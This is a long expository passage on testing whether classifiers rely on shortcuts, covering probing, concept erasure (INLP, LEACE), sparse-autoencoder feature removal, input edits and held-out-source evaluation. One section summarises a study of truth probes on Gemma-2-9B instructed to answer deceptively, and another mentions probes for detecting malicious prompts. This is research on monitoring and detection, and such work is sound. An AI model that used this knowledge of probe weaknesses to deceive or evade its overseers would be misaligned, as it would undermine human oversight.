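Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether the language model BERT relies on the linguistic properties that probes can recover from it. They removed one property at a time from the final representation of each word and measured how often BERT still predicted the word correctly. Before any removal, it did so about 94% of the time. (The words were visible to the model, so the task was easy.)

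Removing any large set of directions can damage a representation, whatever those directions encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. These are their 2020 results:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common value) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
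| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase far more often than chance, yet removing this information did not reduce word accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean that later parts of the network use the property.

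The phrase results support that conclusion for the final layer, although the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the words were masked, so that BERT had to infer them from context, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions.

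The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six properties, and ranking them by importance gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The part-of-speech results are more convincing because removing the property reduced accuracy much more than removing random directions did.

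As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the removed property and retrained the output layer. For parts of speech, this brought accuracy close to or above its original level. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention can fail by leaving some of the shortcut in place or by changing something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both failures with separate validation probes, fitted to data they had not used to design the edit.

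Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target. If the edit is meant to replace a singular subject with a plural one, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards. If the edit is meant to remove the subject's number, the probe should give 50% to each value. When it gives probability *p* to "singular", completeness is

*1 − 2·|p − 0.5|*

A probe that is still 90% sure therefore gives a completeness of 0.2.

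Selectivity measures how little the edit changed another property. It is 1 minus the ratio of the shift in the validation probe's probabilities for that property to the largest possible shift. If the probability of "plural" for another noun falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so an edit that does nothing has a reliability of zero despite its perfect selectivity.

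Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, using sentences in which it had to choose a verb form. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the target was the number of "boy" and the other property was the number of "keys". These are results for the final layer from 2024, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Intervention | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
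|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it pushes the representation to the opposite side of each probe's boundary instead of onto the boundary. With most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, whereas BERT was originally right 98.6% of the time. FGSM and PGD, which find small changes that fool a network, were applied to a nonlinear probe. They were more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, so the best intervention depends on which layer is edited.

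INLP and RLACE may have erased grammatical number from the representation despite their low completeness. Canby and colleagues note that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like an erased representation. Completeness also falls when a probe is confident, even if its output carries no information about the subject. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 95% for every sentence, for example, completeness would be only 0.1.

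The trade-off persists in more recent models, though a better intervention can improve it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and compared a new method, HDMI, with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD. HDMI had perfect completeness and was usually the most reliable, but FGSM was more selective in one set of sentences about reflexive pronouns.

### Erasure can damage a classifier that ignores the shortcut

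A probe that relies partly on the core feature leads erasure to remove some of that feature too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved in 2022 that this can happen under conditions that seem ideal for a probe. They assume that:

- separate coordinates of the representation hold the task features and the shortcut;
- the shortcut's coordinates are enough to separate its values perfectly with a linear probe;
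- for the examples nearest to that clean probe's boundary, the task features would also predict the shortcut correctly;
- the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

Under these assumptions, the fitted probe always gives some weight to the task features. Adding a small weight on these features to the clean probe moves the nearest examples further from the boundary, because the task features agree with the shortcut for those examples. Other examples may move closer, but they started far enough away that this doesn't reduce the margin. The margin therefore grows, even though accuracy was already 100%.

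An invented example shows how much the probe can change. Let *m* be a feature for profession and *g* a feature for gender. The examples nearest the gender boundary have *m* = *g* = 1 or *m* = *g* = −1. The others are farther away, at *m* = −1, *g* = 3 and at *m* = 1, *g* = −3. A probe that uses only *g* has a margin of 1. Weighting *m* and *g* equally increases the margin to 1.41, the largest possible.

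INLP would then remove the direction in which *m* and *g* increase together. A head that used only *m* now receives (*m* − *g*)/2, which depends on gender as strongly as on profession. It gives a score of 0 to all examples with *m* = *g*, which it previously classified correctly. Further rounds can remove information until nothing is left.

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens without the theorem's assumptions. They trained classifiers on data where the shortcut had only one value, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on their representations, with the shortcut matching the label in 50% to 99% of the examples used for removal.

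In an artificial task, the classifier had to find number words and the shortcut was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance (50%) at every correlation between shortcut and label, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. The same happened on MNLI, where negation was the shortcut, whenever the two were correlated. In two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. When the shortcut matched the label in 80% of the artificial examples, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round of removal. By then, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. Under amnesic probing, the fall in accuracy would have counted as evidence that the original classifier used sentence length.

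Despite its guarantee, LEACE can cause the same error if the shortcut is correlated with the label in the data used to fit it. Suppose that in the linear model, with strengths 2 and 3, the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of those examples. A head along *u* does not use the shortcut and is right 97.7% of the time. After LEACE, the same head is right on only 56.8% of examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, but on 99.9% of those where it conflicts. This happens because LEACE makes the head's score uncorrelated with the shortcut. The core signal is correlated with the shortcut in these data, so LEACE cancels that correlation by making the score depend on the shortcut in the opposite direction.

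Fitting LEACE on balanced data, or separately within each label, would leave this head unaffected. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes hiding an attribute overall from hiding it within each task class. It discusses SPLINCE, an eraser that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. SPLINCE would not help in this example, because every combination of the two signals that is uncorrelated with the shortcut classifies equally badly.

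Removing random directions would not expose the error either. In a representation with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the core signal, so the control would show almost no change. The large drop after LEACE would then look like good evidence that the classifier relies on the spurious feature.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, reports a similar result for a failure signal rather than a shortcut. The signal distinguishes cases where Llama-3.1-8B gets a medical question wrong after long reasoning but usually answers it correctly. Erasing it with LEACE reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. About 88% of the signal's direction is shared with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so Liu attributes the drop to entanglement with information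 the task needs and does not conclude that the model uses the failure signal itself.

Even if an edit removes only the intended feature, a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether that feature was a harmful shortcut or a necessary part of the task. A good classifier should also do worse without a necessary feature, such as negation in natural language inference.

### Features used by a probe and by the model

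A researcher can test the separate features that make up a probe's direction instead of erasing the whole attribute. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for the language model Gemma-2-9B, which was told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The probe was for truth, not a shortcut, but the experiment directly tests whether alignment with a probe identifies what a model uses.

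They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a small number of directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and the dictionary here had 16,384 of them. For feature *i*, let *dᵢ* be its direction and *fᵢ* its activation on a given input. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

- by alignment with the probe's weights *w*, which is |*w·dᵢ*|;
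- by how strongly the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responds to a small change in *fᵢ*, averaged over the statements.

The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. We would expect fewer than one by chance, so the rankings are related, but their rank correlation was only 0.10.

The researchers removed each feature by subtracting *fᵢ·dᵢ* from the activations, then let the model continue. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sets of the same size that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model always gave one of the two permitted answers, so the edits had not simply broken it. The probe's score, however, changed much more when they removed the features from the probe's own ranking.

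The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output, so some advantage is unsurprising. The advantage was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the rest. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Random features are also a weak control in a sparse autoencoder, because most features are inactive on any given input and removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

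Tiwari and colleagues got a more useful result for the alignment hypothesis by selecting features differently. A feature contributes *fᵢ·(w·dᵢ)* to the probe's score, so it must be active as well as aligned to affect the score. Removing 16 features chosen for both properties flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned features. Similarly, reliance in the linear model is the product of a shortcut's strength and its alignment with the head.

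Removing these features mainly pushed the model towards answering "False" and did not improve its accuracy. In a test with 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False".

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses sparse autoencoders to remove an actual shortcut from a classifier. They trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish nurses from professors in biographies. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, and the probe was right only 63% of the time on balanced test data.

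SHIFT first finds the features with the largest effect on the classifier's output. A person then judges which are irrelevant to the task, and the method removes those from the model's computation. Marks and colleagues removed 55 features related to gender. After further training on the same biased data, the classifier reached 93% accuracy on the balanced test, as high as a classifier trained on balanced data.

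This result shows that removing a shortcut inside the model can repair a classifier without any conflicting examples. The main objection is that gender is too easy to remove from biographies, because it is present mostly in individual words such as "she" and "his". Researchers who repeated the experiment without the further training obtained these results:

| Features removed | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst-group accuracy |
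|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 in the word-embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 in later layers | 84% | 58.5% |

The embedding layer represents each token before the model has combined it with its context, so most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy required no analysis of later layers. Training a new probe on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles removed worked better still, reaching 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy.

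The objection is to the test, not to SHIFT. SHIFT might also work on shortcuts that nobody can delete from the text, but the experiment can't establish that it does. Researchers still use tests of this design. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) includes one that compares sparse autoencoders by how well removing a few features repairs a classifier that has learned a shortcut such as gender.

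### Steering through an unrelated pathway

Changing a feature's value can also falsely suggest that the model uses that feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when the edit combines two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but doesn't carry the feature.

One thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Somebody then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but whose output isn't connected to anything, so the model's behaviour can't depend on it.

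In an invented example, the neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the direction for grammatical number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1). If a researcher looks for gender along the diagonal between the two axes, copying the diagonal component from "the woman" to "the man" adds (3, 3), giving (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The edit seems to show that the model makes the verb plural when the subject is female.

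Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the representation along which swapping values between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. This search is particularly prone to finding parasite features because it optimises for success on the intervention test itself, but they show that even a restricted class of linear maps can find them. Success under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

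A shortcut direction estimated from correlated data can produce the same illusion without any search. Such a direction can include part of the core direction (see the previous section), so adding it to the representation changes a head's score even if the head ignores the shortcut. Changing only the background in the image would not change that head's score, just as changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence would leave the verb singular.

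### The same concept in biased and unbiased models

An intervention that measures reliance on a shortcut should have less effect on a model trained without the shortcut's correlation. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, compares the same visual concepts in a biased model, trained with the correlation, and an unbiased model, trained without it. It uses automated concept discovery to find candidate shortcuts in the biased model, defines each one by example image regions, and looks for it in the unbiased model.

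The concepts predicted the label on biased data but stopped doing so when the correlation changed. They remained separable in the unbiased model and still corresponded to coherent regions of the image, so the model had not needed to learn the shortcut to encode them. They also became predictive again in that model when the researchers restored the biased data distribution. A concept's ability to predict the label therefore depends partly on the test data and doesn't by itself show that a classifier uses the concept.

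Weakening the image regions that carried the shortcuts changed how much the predictions relied on the shortcuts. This is evidence that those regions play a causal role, and it is more informative than probing, which found the concepts in both models.

The concepts were traceable through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network averages over positions. The result of an intervention can therefore depend on the layer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), also on image classifiers, notes that information may be decodable in a late layer after it stops affecting the output, or may affect the output before a linear probe can easily find it. In its experiments, the effect of a visual cue could spread across the representation while the cue's original location continued to control the prediction. Erasing a shortcut at one layer tests only whether later layers still need it there.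 The classifier may already have used the shortcut to change other parts of the representation, and erasing it would leave those changes in place.

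## Which tests measure the harm directly?

A researcher can test for harm using only the classifier's inputs and outputs, by measuring accuracy on examples where the shortcut conflicts with the correct label, editing the shortcut in the input, or holding out a whole source of data during training. All of these tests can also pick up problems unrelated to the shortcut. Probes and edits to the representation give only indirect evidence of harm, because neither measures how often a classifier fails on real inputs.

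### Accuracy on conflicting examples

This test counts the errors on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. It requires labels for both the task and the shortcut, and enough of these examples. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% measured on that many examples would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

A less obvious problem is that wrong labels can inflate the measured error rate. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether a particular object was present. A question was misleading if the object was absent but objects that usually accompany it were present. On test sets from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, 80% of the questions were misleading, and 21 models gave the wrong answer 28.7% of the time on average. After an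 audit removed questions with wrong or unclear labels, the average error rate was 19.2%.

Conflicting examples are especially likely to be mislabeled. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a monitor but its label says there is no mouse, the annotator may have missed the mouse. The audit mainly checked questions where at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, so its corrections were likely to lower the models' error rate. However, it found only 1 wrong label among 126 randomly chosen questions from this and similar test sets.

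Conflicting examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues tested two models fine-tuned on MNLI for reliance on word overlap. They used HANS, where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and MNLI pairs where the premise contains more than 80% of them.

| Accuracy | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, non-entailment |
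|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large has a 43.7-point gap between entailment and non-entailment on HANS, but only a 3.5-point gap on MNLI. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model relies heavily on overlap if they tested it on HANS, but hardly at all if they used MNLI.

The tests disagree partly because HANS contains grammar that is rare in MNLI. If a pair has full word overlap but no entailment, something else has to change the meaning, such as a passive or an adverb like "probably". "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", and "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors". A model that hasn't learned what passives and these adverbs do will get such pairs wrong even if it doesn't treat overlap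 as evidence of entailment.

The MNLI test may understate reliance on overlap. Its pairs come from the same collection as the training data, so other shortcuts, such as negation words, may lead the model to the right answer. A useful control would test the unfamiliar grammar in pairs with little overlap. If the model failed there too, grammar would explain at least part of its low score on HANS.

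HANS remains difficult for models of this kind. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports overall accuracies of 52.4% for BERT-base and 74.5% for RoBERTa-base after ordinary training. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%.

### Edits that change only the shortcut

An edit to the input keeps the rest of the example fixed, so it avoids comparing easy examples with hard ones. Mohammad and Younis define a model's reliance on a shortcut as

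*reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a control edit*

For Waterbirds, the main edit cuts out the bird and pastes it onto the other type of background, while the control edit pastes it onto a different background of the original type. Both edits leave traces of cutting and pasting, so subtracting the control result removes most of the effect of those traces.

For questions about objects, the test is to erase an object from the image, fill in the gap and ask the model whether the object is there. The control question is about an unrelated object that is also absent. Placebo edits fill in a patch of background about the size of the object. In two models, these edits changed the log-odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object, so editing alone had little effect.

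The erasure was often incomplete. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 edited images. A model that answers "yes" because of a leftover shadow isn't relying on the surrounding scene. Leaving out those images lowered average reliance from 0.27 to 0.23 but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

A placebo edit should be as strong as the real one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found that changes in blur or brightness were too weak as controls. The paper tests images chosen for their extreme scores, and almost any large edit would move those scores back towards the average. Its stronger placebo replaces the background with another of the same type, or moves a watermark without removing it. All the shortcuts confirmed in the first round of tests also passed this stricter control. *Inference Dynamics* uses a similar placebo, running the same editing software on the same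 part of the image but keeping the shortcut.

If an edit changes the classifier's output, the change is evidence of failure only if the correct label stays the same. So an edit that tests a necessary feature, such as negation, has to remove the feature without changing the correct label, which usually means rewriting other words.

Ravuru and Srivastava use one language model to rewrite a sentence pair without the suspected feature and another to check that the relation between the sentences is unchanged. A short program confirms that the feature is gone. Failed rewrites go back to the first model with feedback. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label.

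Of ten tested features that were correlated with labels in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination multiplied the odds of the associated label by about 10 in the data.

These edits can't hold everything else fixed. When an example had several suspected features, the editor usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. Filtering the edits may also leave only the examples whose shortcut is easiest to separate from the meaning. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor must leave even awkward phrasing alone and can mark an edit as impossible. A second model checks the rewrites, and those that still fail after one correction are discarded.

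A language model can also change a text's style when rewriting it. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the first rewrite with the second, so that the model has edited both versions. In its experiments on reward models, which score the quality of a response, this gave significantly different estimates from comparing a single rewrite with the original. Ravuru and Srivastava's more recent method instead checks each rewrite and compares it with the original.

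### From reliance to harm

To predict harm from reliance, a researcher also needs to know how often the shortcut misleads. Mohammad and Younis use the formula

*predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of inputs where the shortcut misleads*

For example, if the shortcut misleads on 20% of inputs, a model with an ordinary error rate of 5% and a reliance of 0.3 should misclassify 11% of all inputs.

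Reliance ranked 18 models fairly well by how often they wrongly reported an object in unedited photographs from COCO, another image collection (rank correlation 0.78). But on a different benchmark, with nine models that were not used to design the measure, it predicted nothing beyond each model's general tendency to answer "yes".

The predicted error rates were less accurate than the rankings. For test sets where 80% of the questions were misleading, the average predicted error on OpenImages was 32.1%, compared with a measured error of 28.7%. On COCO, the prediction was 37.0% and the measured error was 7.8%. About 70% of COCO's misleading questions were answered correctly by all 21 models, compared with 31% of those from OpenImages. A shortcut does less harm when the other evidence is clear, as in the linear model with a strong core signal.

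### Holding out whole data sources

Researchers often build a training set by combining several datasets. If one contains mostly positive examples and another mostly negative ones, a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset an example came from instead of the intended category. An ordinary random split hides this because every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing on it can reveal the problem, even if nobody has identified the shortcut beforehand.

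In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to classifiers that use a language model's activations to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts from 17 sources, 11 of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out sources. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. Accuracy also fell on sources that contained both kinds of prompt, so the single-category sources can't explain the whole drop.

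To look for the features responsible, Fomin compared the classifier's weights with and without each source. If *wⱼ* is the weight of feature *j* after training on all sources, and *wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾* is its weight when source *i* is left out, the feature's coefficient retention is

*rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ*

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all sources, and leaving out each source in turn gives weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, because most of its weight depends on the third source. A negative retention means the weight changed sign.

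Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted sparse-autoencoder features in Llama were shortcuts, compared with 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the threshold, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. For example, a feature that detects a real type of malicious prompt would also lose its weight if only one source contained that type. Removing the 14 flagged features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this small change to other features compensating for the removed ones, and does not claim that the flagged features cause the drop on held-out sources.

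A drop in performance on a held-out source may not come from a shortcut, because the new source may contain harder or less familiar examples, like those in HANS. A small drop doesn't rule one out either, since holding out one source won't expose a shortcut that all of them share, perhaps because their creators used the same methods. The test also requires training a separate classifier for each source, which takes a lot of compute when training is slow.

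### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

If the shortcut is unknown, a researcher can start by generating candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose patterns as short programs, then check whether each pattern correlates with the labels. On CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are a known shortcut, the patterns covered six of the eight groups and missed "male" and "female". The method can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple rule, such as topic or style.

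*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead searches the representation for directions that lead examples of different classes to the same prediction. For example, a classifier might label both a waterbird over water and a landbird over water as waterbirds, and one thing they share is the water.

The search starts with held-out examples on which the model is confident. For each class, it combines examples that the model classifies correctly with examples from other classes that it mistakes for that class. (In practice, the researchers approximate these groups by splitting each class into low-loss and high-loss halves.) It then learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix *A*, and projects each representation *h* onto the space they span:

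*s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀh*

Training chooses *A* so that the existing head makes the same prediction from *s* alone, while keeping *s* close to *h*. The projection should therefore contain whatever both groups share that leads to the prediction. Finally, the method retrains the head to predict the correct class from *h* but to do badly from *s* alone.

The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes, for comparison, a new head trained on the same held-out data. Neither method used shortcut labels for training.

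| Dataset | Ordinary training | New head | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI (another name for MNLI) | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on every dataset, but retraining the head accounts for most of the improvement. The search for shortcut directions added more than about 3 points only on CelebA. On CheXpert, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%.

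The results also don't show that the directions represent shortcuts. On CheXpert, even randomly chosen directions improved worst-group accuracy. If a landbird looks like a waterbird because of its shape, the shared direction would include part of the core feature. The method needs no shortcut labels for training, but Zheng and colleagues needed them to calculate worst-group accuracy. Without labels, a researcher would have to inspect examples that score highly along a direction, identify a candidate shortcut and test it separately.

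### Diagnosing one suspected shortcut

Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia classifier relies on a metal token visible in some X-rays. Zheng and colleagues mention a similar earlier case in which the tokens differed between hospitals. The numbers below are invented.

The researcher fits a linear probe to detect the token, using equal numbers of images with and without it for each diagnosis. If the probe is 98% accurate on new images, the token is decodable, but the classifier may not use it. If the probe does no better than chance, the classifier could still use a nonlinear signal or have used the token at an earlier layer. The researcher should therefore test whether the classifier relies on the token in either case.

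**Editing the input** shows whether the classifier's output depends on the token, but not whether that dependence causes errors. The researcher removes the token from 200 images and, as a placebo, moves it to another corner in copies of the same images. Removing it changes the predicted probability of pneumonia by 18 percentage points on average, and moving it changes the probability by 2, so the output depends on the token. If both changes were small and the edit had removed the token completely, the classifier would not noticeably rely on it in these images. The token would then be harmless for this classifier even if it were decodable, although a new head could still learn to use it.

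One direct test is to measure accuracy on conflicting examples. Suppose the token usually accompanies pneumonia in the training data. The conflicting examples are pneumonia patients without a token and healthy patients with one. The classifier gets 94% of the images that follow the usual pattern right, but only 210 of 300 conflicting ones (70%).

The drop could also occur because the conflicting images come from a different scanner or show milder disease. To check, the researcher edits the token in the conflicting images so that it agrees with the diagnosis. If accuracy rises to 92%, the token accounts for most of the drop. If it stays near 70%, the cause is probably something else, such as another shortcut or a weak signal for pneumonia.

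If accuracy had not dropped, the classifier could still rely on the token but have enough evidence of pneumonia to classify these patients correctly. The absence of a drop would apply only to similar patients, and a small sample could miss a moderate drop.

To locate the cause, the researcher then freezes the representation and fits a new head on images where the token is unrelated to the diagnosis. If accuracy on new conflicting images rises from 70% to 88%, the representation contained enough information about pneumonia and the old head used it badly. If accuracy hardly changes, the representation may have lost information about pneumonia or mixed it with information about the token, or there may have been too few images to fit the new head.

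Retraining only a model's head can improve robustness, but it doesn't always. Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8% this way. On MNLI, a new head lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness, while a method that trained the whole model raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points.

The researcher can also estimate the token's direction separately within each diagnosis and erase it from the representation. If this improves accuracy on conflicting images and erasing random directions does not, the classifier was probably using the token through that direction. If accuracy falls, the erasure may have removed information about pneumonia.

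If removing one direction doesn't change the classifier's predictions, the classifier may still rely on the token, because the network may encode it in several directions. On the measure of improvement used in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), removing one direction for the CelebA shortcut scored 22.6, while retraining the classifier on examples with the shortcut changed scored 70.6.
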